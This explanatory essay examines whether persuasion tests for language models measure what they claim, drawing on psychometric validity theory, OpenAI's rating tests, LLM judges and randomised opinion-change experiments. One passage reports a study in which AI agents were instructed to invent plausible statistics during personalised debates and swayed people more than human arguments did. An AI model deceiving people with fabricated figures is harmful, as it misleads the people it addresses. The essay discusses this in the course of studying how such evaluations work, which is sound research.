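# Construct validity of persuasion evaluations for language models

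## What a persuasion test claims to measure, and how such a claim is checked

A persuasion evaluation tests how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people think or do. The researcher usually gives the model a position to argue, for instance that a city should close its centre to cars, and then collects many responses to what the model writes. These may be ratings of the message, changes of opinion or donations, and the researcher uses them to compute a score. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and regulators have become interested in the results.

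Nobody can directly observe a model's ability to persuade, just as nobody can directly observe a person's intelligence or anxiety. Psychologists call such a property a construct when a test is meant to measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. A persuasion score with poor construct validity may still be a good measure of something else, such as how long the model's messages are, how capable the model is in general, how readily it follows instructions, or how convincing its text looks to a reader who remains unconvinced.

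### What counts as persuasion

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe lists what uncontroversial cases of persuasion have in common instead of defining it strictly. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Persuasion* gives his five features: the influence is successful, is intentional, happens through communication, leaves the persuadee (the person being influenced, or in some tests another language model) some freedom of choice, and changes the persuadee's mental state. In *Persuasion*, Miller and Levine similarly hold that persuasion excludes force and ends in private acceptance.

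Private acceptance is hard to test for. A participant may tell a researcher that she now favours the car ban only because she has guessed that the researcher wants that answer. She has complied without changing her opinion. Psychologists call such a change in answers a demand effect.

Success and intent also need adjusting before they fit a test of a machine. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers experiments up to October 2025, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move what someone believes, feels or does towards a goal fixed beforehand. It also requires a study to report some human outcome. An attempt can fail under this definition, which suits a test because tests must be able to record failure. Whether a language model can intend anything mostly doesn't matter here, since the researcher writes the goal into the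 instructions.

Neither definition specifies how the change must come about. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that a person can inspect and weigh. Manipulation bypasses or corrupts that process through deceit, pressure or the use of a known bias. The boundary is disputed, since a frightening description of a real danger could count as either, but some cases are clear. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Timm and colleagues instructed AI agents to invent plausible statistics and use them in personalised debates. The agents shifted people's stances more than standard human arguments did. A test that records only the size of the shift cannot distinguish persuasion by fabricated figures from persuasion by true ones.

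So "persuasion" refers to at least two constructs: the capacity to change minds with arguments and facts, and the capacity to change minds by whatever works. Both are worth measuring, though someone worried about election interference would probably want the second, broader one. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

A model's ability to persuade when it tries is also distinct from its willingness to try when asked. A model that declines to argue for a conspiracy theory gets zero on any test that counts refusals as failures, but that score doesn't measure how well the model could persuade if someone removed its safeguards. Real-world influence differs from both because it depends on who encounters the model and how long they listen. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots persuade voters about as well, per person reached, as video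 advertisements made by people. However, getting voters to talk to a chatbot is expensive, which limits what it can achieve in a campaign.

### The main families of test

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. A person or another language model reads a message and rates how persuasive it is on a scale, or picks the more persuasive of two messages. This measures perceived persuasiveness, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. For example, Simchon and colleagues, in a study that Noels and colleagues cover, reported that political advertisements matched to personality beat generic ones, based on people's judgements of the advertisements.

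In a before-and-after experiment, participants state an opinion, are randomly assigned to meet the persuader or not, and state their opinion again. The persuasive effect is the difference in opinion change between those who met the persuader and a control group. A careful study uses an active control, a group that has a comparable conversation on an unrelated topic, so that the two groups differ only in whether someone tried to persuade them. Noels and colleagues cite a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a single written message moved policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points relative to controls.

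Other tests measure behaviour, such as whether the persuadee signs a petition, gives money or changes an answer in a quiz. Actions are harder to fake than ratings on a scale, but they have many causes besides a changed mind, and some, such as signing a petition, take almost no effort.

Finally, a researcher can replace the human listener with a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. This allows thousands of conversations in an afternoon. Under the definition Noels and colleagues use, such a test does not observe persuasion, because it measures no human outcome. It produces a prediction about people that researchers still have to check with human participants.

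### Why no single yardstick will do

The obvious way to check a test is to compare its results with the outcome it should predict. An employer who gives applicants a block-sorting task can later check whether the good sorters became good workers. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what research a test needs before publication, and found that many tests had no such outcome to compare with. No single event, for example, would prove that a person is anxious by disposition. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to check a test in this situation, which they took to arise whenever no criterion is fully adequate to define the quality being tested.

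Opinion change in a randomised experiment is only one indicator of persuasion, so it shouldn't be treated as the truth against which every other test is marked, though there are decent reasons to trust such experiments more than ratings. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with a test in which counting the dots in a drawing is supposed to show "compulsive rigidity", and psychiatrists' ratings are the criterion. A psychiatrist might turn out to have called a patient rigid because the man straightened a desk blotter, and counting dots could be as good a sample of the trait as that. An opinion that someone enters on a slider two minutes after a chat is a similarly limited sample of persuasion, since the change may disappear within days.

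A pattern of predictions takes the place of the single criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition. In further results, it correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect a different pattern if the test measured ambition, and the near-zero correlations are as important as the high ones in ruling that interpretation out.

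Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws linking a construct to other constructs and to observables its nomological network. For the persuasiveness of language models, this network still has few links. A more persuasive model should change people's views more when those views are weakly held than when they are tied to identity, and some of the change should remain after a week. If the construct is rational persuasion, the effect should also shrink when the model can't use its best reasons. The claim that a test measures persuasiveness has content because these predictions could turn out to be false.

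However, people who mean different things by a construct cannot agree on whether a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. A result that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Researchers will disagree in the same way if one uses "persuasion" only for persuasion by argument and the other includes persuasion by any route, and they may not notice that they disagree about the word's meaning.

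Cronbach and Meehl also wanted validity reported as a matter of degree, not as a verdict. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share. That share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent, and reporting this range, though it is wide, is more honest than calling the test valid.

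### Agreement that counts, and agreement that does not

A new test's agreement with an old one is limited evidence that it measures what it claims to, though researchers often report nothing more. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test combines a trait with a method and that both affect the scores, so two tests may agree partly because their methods are similar. They described reliability, the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated, as agreement between two attempts to measure one trait by methods as similar as possible. Validity requires tests of the same trait to agree even when their methods are as different as possible (convergent validity). It also requires that a test not merely track something else, such as general capability (discriminant validity).

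Seeing both requires several traits, each measured by several methods, with all the correlations in one table. Campbell and Fiske reprint data that Kelley and Krey collected on schoolchildren in 1934. The children's ratings of one another for courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings for honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Children probably rated classmates they liked highly on everything. The ratings had a reliability of .82, so they would have looked excellent on their own.

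A test can also fail because it agrees too well with the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts, which supposedly measured one and the same ability, correlated with one another at between .23 and .31. They correlated at least as strongly, on the whole, with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The data gave no reason to believe in social intelligence as a separate dimension. A persuasion test faces the same danger with general capability: if it ranks models exactly as a mathematics exam does, it may be an expensive mathematics exam. (It may also be that cleverer models really are more persuasive, which is why the correlation alone cannot decide the matter.)

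*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) carries the two requirements over to language-model benchmarks and expresses them through a latent factor model, in which hidden quantities plus error produce the observed scores. A small version of such a model makes Campbell and Fiske's point in numbers. Write a language model's score on rating test *i* as

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*P* + *b*ᵢ*L* + *e*ᵢ

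where *P* is its capacity to persuade, *L* its tendency to write at length and *e*ᵢ random error. Let *P*, *L* and the scores all have a variance of 1, and let *P*, *L* and the errors be uncorrelated. The correlation between two tests is then *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂. If both tests weight persuasion at 0.2 and length at 0.9, they correlate at 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85. That would look like splendid agreement in any paper, and persuasion accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in either score.

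Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske note that a tendency to agree with everything may be a nuisance to one tester and the object of study for another. Later statistical work has not resolved this ambiguity. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise the approach, still lists it among the approach's problems, along with models that fail to converge on a solution.

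### Validity of a test, a reading or a decision

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, shifted the discussion of validity from tests to the meaning of their scores. In his account, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself, so the same score can support one interpretation but not another. He also named the two ways an interpretation can go wrong. Construct under-representation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses part of what it should cover. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something unrelated to the construct systematically affects the scores.

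A persuasion test that uses only single written messages about tax policy under-represents persuasion if the claim is about conversation or about health. Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick calls it irrelevant difficulty when, for example, poor readers lose marks on a test of subject knowledge, and irrelevant easiness when clues in the format let people answer correctly without the skill. Refusals can be an irrelevant difficulty because they lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to ability. Headings and bullet points may be an irrelevant easiness if they make a message look well argued.

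Messick acknowledged that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power" as the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics defined it. In persuasion tests, the obvious candidates for such disagreement are fluency, warmth and the amount of information.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this tradition had made validity too complicated. On their view, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations are at best evidence of this. The causal definition is attractive here because it exposes the fault in the 0.85 example above, where a common cause other than persuasion produces nearly all of the agreement. It also favours experiments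 that change one thing and measure the effect on the score.

The causal approach also requires that persuasiveness exist as a single attribute of a model, and it may not. A model might persuade vaccine doubters by drawing on the research literature and donors by flattering them, with no common capacity behind the two results. An average over both would then describe the test results without measuring any attribute. Messick's approach allows such an average, provided that nobody infers more from it than it supports, but the causal approach does not. Nobody has yet shown that a single attribute exists, so it seems safer to treat it as a hypothesis.

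*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) offers the most practical procedure, which is to write down the argument that leads from the responses to the claim, including every assumption, and then ask how plausible each step is. For a persuasion score that a developer uses to judge risk, the argument might assume that the slider answers reflect what participants think, and that the model, not the experience of taking part, changed those answers. It might also assume that other topics and other participants would give similar results, that the instructions brought out the best the model can do, and that people outside a study would respond much as paid participants do. The final step might be that a score above some threshold is reason enough to hold the model back.

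Each sentence of the argument needs its own evidence. A control group supports the claim about cause but not the claim about people outside the study. Writing the argument out this way makes it fairly easy to see when all the evidence supports the first two sentences but the conclusion depends on the last.

### Five sources of evidence in the testing *Standards*

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the common rulebook for American testing, published jointly by the American Psychological Association (APA), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition dates from 2014, and NCME's *Testing Standards* page records its open-access release in March 2021. A revision is under way, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who will carry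 it out.

The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, considers this combination of interpretation and use to be progress after a century of disagreement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks it is a mistake, because what a score means and whether to act on it are different concerns that require different methods. Cizek's separation is useful for persuasion tests because a score can be a sound measure of perceived persuasiveness and still be a poor basis for a release decision.

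The 2014 edition groups the evidence into five categories, which overlap with Messick's earlier list of six aspects of validity but do not match it one to one.

Evidence from test content concerns whether the tasks cover the construct. In a persuasion test, the relevant content includes the topics, the kinds of persuadee and the form of contact. Noels and colleagues found studies in politics, public health, e-commerce, charity and the fight against misinformation. A test that draws on one of these fields supports a claim about that field. The instructions to the model are also part of the test content, since a carelessly written prompt gives a poor sample of the model's ability.

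Response processes are what goes on in test-takers as they produce their answers. Cronbach and Meehl mention mathematics tests on which students make mistakes because they misread the question. A persuasion test is unusual because the persuadee gives the answer but the model gets the score. A researcher would want to know whether participants read the message, what they say changed their minds, and whether they guessed the purpose of the study. The researcher would also read the transcripts to see whether the model argued, refused, or made up figures.

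A test's internal structure is how its parts relate to one another. For an overall score to be meaningful, a model that persuades better than its rivals on immigration should also tend to do so on pensions. If the ranking changes with every topic, the overall score averages over different things. But high consistency does not prove that a test is good. Cronbach and Meehl warn that consistency supports an interpretation of the score only where the theory of the construct calls for it, and a bias towards long messages would also produce consistent results across topics.

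Relations to other variables cover most of what Campbell and Fiske asked for, including comparisons with other persuasion tests, with general capability and with outcomes in the world. These comparisons are harder to make for language models than for schoolchildren because there are far fewer models to test. If a study of ten models finds a correlation of .60 between two tests, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.05 to .89, assuming that the models are independent. Several often come from the same developer, so the real uncertainty is larger. Experiments help because researchers can vary a single model's messages thousands of times.

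Consequences of testing are the most disputed of the five. Messick held that bad consequences count against validity when a fault in the test, such as irrelevant variance, causes them. For example, a release threshold based on ratings could block a wordy but harmless model and pass a terse but persuasive one. Testing can also lead developers to train their models to do well on the test. Cronbach and Meehl repeat a rule about coaching pupils that applies here. If coaching raises the test score but schoolwork stays the same, the test was a poor measure.

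Psychology does not always follow these rules. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers carry out the checks Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Any judgment of persuasion evaluations for language models, a field only a few years old, should take into account that this standard is hard for any field to meet.

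### How language-model benchmarks fare

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often language-model tests in general meet such a standard in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model and then human reviewers screened those papers, leaving 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same list of questions about each paper.

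Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about two papers in five measured something with a widely agreed definition. Some 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers' standard was not strict, because they also accepted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2 per cent) compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

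The review has its own weaknesses. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also point out that they missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as many persuasion tests used in release decisions are. The figures therefore describe practices in the surrounding field and don't estimate how good persuasion tests are.

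Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, of which the most relevant to persuasion is to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon." They advise separately testing any other skills that a benchmark requires. For example, if a benchmark needs a strict answer format, they suggest first checking which models can produce it. They also recommend analyzing errors to see whether failures correlate with something the benchmark was not meant to measure.

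### A worked example: the long-winded model

Suppose a developer tests two models, A and B, by asking people to rate each model's messages for persuasiveness from 0 to 100. Model A's messages score 12 points higher than Model B's and are also more than twice as long. These numbers are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 600 | 250 |
| Rating by the first panel | 72 | 60 |
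| Rating by a new panel a week later | 71 | 60 |
| Rating by a language model | 75 | 62 |
| Panel rating, A cut to 250 words with every reason kept | 61 | 60 |
| Panel rating, B padded to 600 words with no new reason | 72 | 70 |
| Persuasive effect against a control group, in points | 4 | 4 |

Several reasonable checks would miss the problem. A new panel reproduces the gap, but this shows only that the test is reliable. The language model's ratings match people's, but it too is rating a text, and may favor long messages for the same reason people do. A review of the topics would find nothing wrong, because they are not the source of the problem.

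Doubts about whether the ratings measure persuasion would start with their correlations with other variables. If the developer added more models and found that ratings correlated .70 with length, then by Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning at least 49 per cent of the reliable variation would be due to something other than persuasion, provided that persuasion is defined as independent of length. The conclusion depends heavily on that definition, because better models might both write more and argue better.

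The edited messages show that the raters were rewarding length. Shortening A's text while keeping its reasons removes 11 points of the 12-point gap between A and B, and padding B's text also closes most of it. A separate measurement of persuasive effect, using a different method, found that the longer messages changed opinions no more than the shorter ones did, within the precision of the experiment. Ruling out a one-point difference would take many participants.

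If the last row instead showed that A's original messages move opinions by 7 points, B's by 4, and A's shortened messages also by 4, then the extra length would itself be changing opinions, perhaps through repetition, even though it adds no reasons. All 7 points would count towards how far model A can shift opinion, but they would not show that A has the better arguments, because A's 250-word messages kept all of its arguments and did no better than B's.

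## Ratings of how persuasive a message seems

OpenAI used ratings like those in the invented example when it classed its models o1 and o3-mini as a "medium" persuasion risk. In two of the tests behind that grade, people judged how persuasive a text seemed, but neither test measured whether anyone had changed their mind.

### OpenAI's rating tests

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with 4 million members where someone posts an opinion (for instance, that guests should take off their shoes at the door) and others argue against it. The poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. OpenAI used the forum for a test in its *o1 system card* (2024), a document about the model's abilities and risks. It collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators then saw a post with a reply from either a person or a model, and graded the reply's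 persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations.

OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, which it defines as the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. It doesn't explain how it treats ties, which must be common on a five-point scale. Suppose half of a model's replies get a 4 and half a 5, while half of the human replies get a 3 and half a 4. Of the four equally likely pairings, the model's reply gets the higher grade in three and ties in one, so the model scores 75 under OpenAI's definition. Counting the tie as half a win, as statisticians often do, would raise the score to 87.5.

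GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored between about 80 and 90, below the 95 that OpenAI treats as clearly superhuman. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports a score in the same range for o3-mini, so five models of different abilities got nearly the same score. The models may be equally persuasive, or evaluators may give high grades to any fluent, well-organised reply. The results are consistent with both explanations. OpenAI also called o1's arguments "similarly persuasive" to human ones, which is odd given that its replies win eight or nine times out of ten.

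Another problem is that OpenAI's procedure doesn't require evaluators to hold the opinion a reply is challenging. A delta means that a reply changed the mind of the person who held the opinion, perhaps because it addressed that person's particular worry. The human replies were presumably included because they had persuaded someone, but the evaluators rated only how persuasive they seemed. A model could therefore outscore them with replies that would never have earned a delta.

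In OpenAI's second rating test, models write short political messages meant to persuade people on social media, and raters choose the more persuasive of two. Both messages in a pair support the same side and come from the same prompt, so the raters' own politics can't explain the result. The safeguarded version of o1 refused the task, so OpenAI instead tested a version without those safeguards, which keeps refusals from affecting the score.

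That version of o1 won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o. In the o3-mini card, o1 beat GPT-4o with 53.3 per cent, so the two models had swapped places. OpenAI compares against the latest GPT-4o in use, which may have changed in between. The swing may also be noise, but neither card gives the number of comparisons. With 1,000 behind each figure, a swing of six points would be unlikely by chance, while with 200 it would be quite ordinary. (OpenAI's other two persuasion tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, are games between models and involve no ratings.)

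### Whether ratings predict opinion change

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that o1's risk grade rests mainly on raters' perceptions, without experimental evidence that anyone's attitude changed. They argue that perceived persuasiveness rarely matches a message's actual effect on attitudes, so such a test could greatly overestimate or underestimate persuasiveness. They mostly exempt Anthropic from this criticism because it asked people for their opinions before and after reading.

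Part of their evidence is a 2018 review by O'Keefe of research on pretesting, in which a campaign shows people draft messages and runs the one they rate highest. He gathered 151 comparisons where researchers had measured both how persuasive two messages seemed and how well each worked. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. If we treat the comparisons as independent, a rough confidence interval runs from 50 to 66 per cent, so ratings could be modestly useful or useless. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −.053.

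*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions instead of ratings. The researchers first measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues in a survey experiment with 67,215 observations, each pairing one respondent with one message. Then 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions of how well the messages had worked, and 21,247 laypeople made 63,442. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople generally overestimated the effects by a lot, but once the researchers corrected for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than theirs. Practitioners with long experience or expertise in the issue did not predict better than other practitioners. Predicting what will persuade the public is not quite the same as rating how persuasive a message seems, but it is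 very close to choosing the more persuasive of two political posts.

The task may be hard because the differences to be predicted are small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that alternative versions of a message differ little in their effects, and that the differences vary a lot. Ratings might do better at separating a good message from a very bad one, but developers mostly compare models that all write competently.

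Research on covid messages gives mixed evidence on whether judgments of persuasiveness predict a message's actual effects. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several short messages as more persuasive than a control message. Four of these messages increased intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks, and their forecasts correlated with the results. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. With only seven messages tested, these findings may not generalise.

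### The case for ratings

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, defend ratings as a proxy for actual effectiveness. Across 40 cases, they found an average correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and how effective it was. They concluded that ratings are valuable when designing a campaign and when actual effectiveness is difficult or impossible to measure.

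People might rate a message as persuasive because it has already changed their minds, which would make the rating a result of persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested this on data about fear appeals, which try to frighten people into acting. Two samples of 202 and 204 people favoured the view that the perception comes first. This is fairly weak evidence about cause, because both samples were cross-sectional, with no measurements over time. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) instead used a randomised trial over time. According to the summary in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ads against vaping that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much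 later.

The critics' main point, though, is about what these correlations compare. For example, six readers might each read one of two messages about closing a city centre to cars.

| Reader | Message | Rating | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 80 | 6 |
| 2 | X | 60 | 4 |
| 3 | X | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | Y | 70 | 7 |
| 5 | Y | 50 | 5 |
| 6 | Y | 30 | 3 |

Across the six readers, ratings and opinion changes correlate at .83, but message X has the higher average rating (60 against 50) and the smaller average effect (4 against 5), so choosing the message with the higher rating would mean choosing the less persuasive one. The ratings could reflect differences between readers more than differences between messages if some readers were already close to supporting the ban, and so rated either message highly and also moved further towards it.

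The average of .41 is this kind of correlation across individuals. A developer wants to know which model's messages change opinions more, which requires correlations across messages or models. The vaping trial is evidence against the critics' view only if the ads with higher ratings worked better, not just if the ads worked better on participants who gave higher ratings.

There is also now less reason to think that real effects are too hard to measure. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So a developer that can't observe behaviour can still ask people what they think or intend to do after reading a message. This is possible, though it takes more participants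 than a rating test because opinion changes are small and noisy.

### Scoring persuasive style

Ratings are easier to defend when the researcher claims to measure only how persuasive a text sounds. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) defines persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader through rhetorical devices, and states that it doesn't measure whether the writing succeeds.

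Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral rewrite short texts, such as clickbait, political debate and requests for donations, to sound more or less persuasive at a similar length. This gave 2,697 pairs of original and rewrite. Three annotators compared each pair, chose the text with more persuasive language, and rated the difference as marginal (1 point), moderate (2) or heavy (3). The points are negative if the annotator chose the original, and the pair's score is the average across annotators. For example, if one annotator finds the rewrite heavily more persuasive, another finds it moderately more persuasive, and the third marginally prefers the original, the score is (3 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1.33.

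An average near zero can mean that raters saw little difference or that they disagreed strongly. For example, scores of 1, −1 and 1 average 0.33, and so do scores of 3, −3 and 1.

The researchers then trained a smaller language model to predict these averages from the two texts, so they could score new models without new annotators. They found that giving LLaMA3 different personas changed how persuasive its language was, even when they only asked it to paraphrase.

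The annotators agreed fairly well, at .61 after a correction for chance, but the researchers redid annotations when two annotators agreed too little, which tends to raise that figure. They recruited only people with a degree in the arts or humanities, which makes sense for spotting rhetoric but provides little evidence about whom the rhetoric would persuade. Because the models wrote somewhat longer texts when asked to be more persuasive and shorter ones when asked to be less persuasive, the scoring model may have learned to reward length. For texts from ChangeMyView, the forum in OpenAI's test, the annotators' choices showed no agreement with the instruction to sound more persuasive.

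### What agreement with a model judge shows

More often, researchers use a general-purpose language model as the judge and report how often its choices match those of human raters. High agreement supports using the judge in place of those raters on similar texts. If the raters reported perceived persuasiveness, the judge predicts perceived persuasiveness too.

A judge's agreement with human ratings only loosely constrains how well its scores predict persuasive effect. Suppose that, across messages, the judge's scores correlate .80 with human ratings, and the ratings correlate .30 with persuasive effect. The correlation between the judge's scores and persuasive effect could then be anywhere from −.33 to .81. It would be .24 if the scores contained no information about persuasive effect beyond what the ratings contain.

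Reported agreement can itself be flattering. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks of general answer quality, none of them about persuasion, and collected about 541,000 judgements. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement we would expect by luck. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only .511. Luck probably doesn't explain that whole gap. With two equally common verdicts, *p*ₑ is .5, and 84.9 per cent agreement would give a kappa of .70. Norman and colleagues leave out items that people called a tie when they compute the percentage, which may account for much of the rest.

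Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above .95 but still favoured answers because of their position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen's rate was 19.2 percentage points away from half, and Gemini's was 12.5. High reliability is easy to achieve in this set-up because the researchers turned off most of the randomness in the judges' output, and even a judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly reliable. A judge that does well on one benchmark may also do badly on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct. Researchers who want to use a model to judge persuasion therefore need to validate it on that task.

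Earlier work reported that judges have a substantial bias toward longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below .011 in all 21 judges. They used a single set of judging instructions about general quality and didn't hold quality constant, so a judge that overvalued length could still show a correlation near zero if the longer answers happened to be worse. In a persuasion test, a preference for longer messages might not be pure bias. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the theory that less involved readers take the number of reasons as a sign of strength. If that is correct, a judge that prefers longer messages would be partly right about those readers.

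Reliability figures also depend on how much the scored texts vary in quality. One common coefficient is the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. A judge with an error variance of 1 has a reliability of .80 on messages whose quality has a variance of 4, but only .50 on messages whose quality has a variance of 1, even though its error variance is the same for both sets. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published study for treating a low value as a sign that the model can't judge. A persuasion test that compares similar messages from several leading models would have the same problem.

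Using several model judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their agreement reflected a pattern common to models rather than human judgement. They still ranked the three set-ups being compared in the same order as the annotators did, so they were adequate for a coarse ranking. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows that judges blind to the property they are supposed to assess can still reproduce 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that responded only to length or polish might reproduce persuasion labels about as well.

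A better check is to compare a judge's scores with measured opinion change, message by message. Anthropic reported that model-based scores did not correlate well with the human responses in its own experiment. But people who read the same argument also agreed little on how much it changed their opinion, so measuring the judge's accuracy would require many readers per message.

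## Randomised experiments that measure opinion change

Comparing ratings with opinion change is useful only if researchers can measure opinion change well. They usually measure it with a randomised experiment, and the result depends heavily on what the control group does and on which issues and messages the researchers choose.

### The design step by step

Suppose a researcher runs a before-and-after experiment on how well a model argues for closing a city centre to cars. Participants give their opinions on a slider from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and a computer randomly assigns them to the model or the control group before they answer again. The persuasive effect is

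*E* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average opinions before and after in the group that met the model, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the same averages in the control group. With invented numbers:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| Control | 43 | 45 | 2 |

The persuasive effect is 9 − 2 = 7 points. Without a control group, the researcher would have reported 9.

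Random assignment makes the groups nearly alike at the start, so the researcher could skip the first question and compare only the final answers. Here that gives 51 − 45 = 6 points, which differs by one point from the estimate based on changes because the groups happened to start one point apart. Asking the question at the start as well usually makes the estimate more precise. Suppose each group has 500 people, opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and answers before and after correlate .90. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is then about 1.9 points using final answers alone and 0.85 using changes. If the true effect were 3 points, the researcher would probably miss it using final answers alone and detect it using changes. However, people may remember their first answer and stay close to it.

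### What the control group removes

The 9-point change in the model group could have several causes. Suppose answering the question twice adds 1 point because people think about it a bit more, taking part in a longer study adds 1, guessing that the researcher wants agreement adds 2, the bare statement that the city should ban cars adds 1, and the model's reasons add 4. The measured effect then depends on the control group.

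| What the control group does | Change in control group | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an argument against an indisputable fact | 0 | 9 |
| Reads nothing | 1 | 8 |
| Has a conversation on an unrelated topic | 2 | 7 |
| Reads a bare statement of the position | 5 | 4 |

If the construct is persuasion with reasons, the last row gives the right answer. If it is persuasion by whatever works, the right answer is 5, because people who agree after a bare assertion have also changed their minds. None of the four controls gives exactly 5. (The example assumes that the causes simply add up and that a bare statement reveals the researcher's purpose as clearly as a full argument does.)

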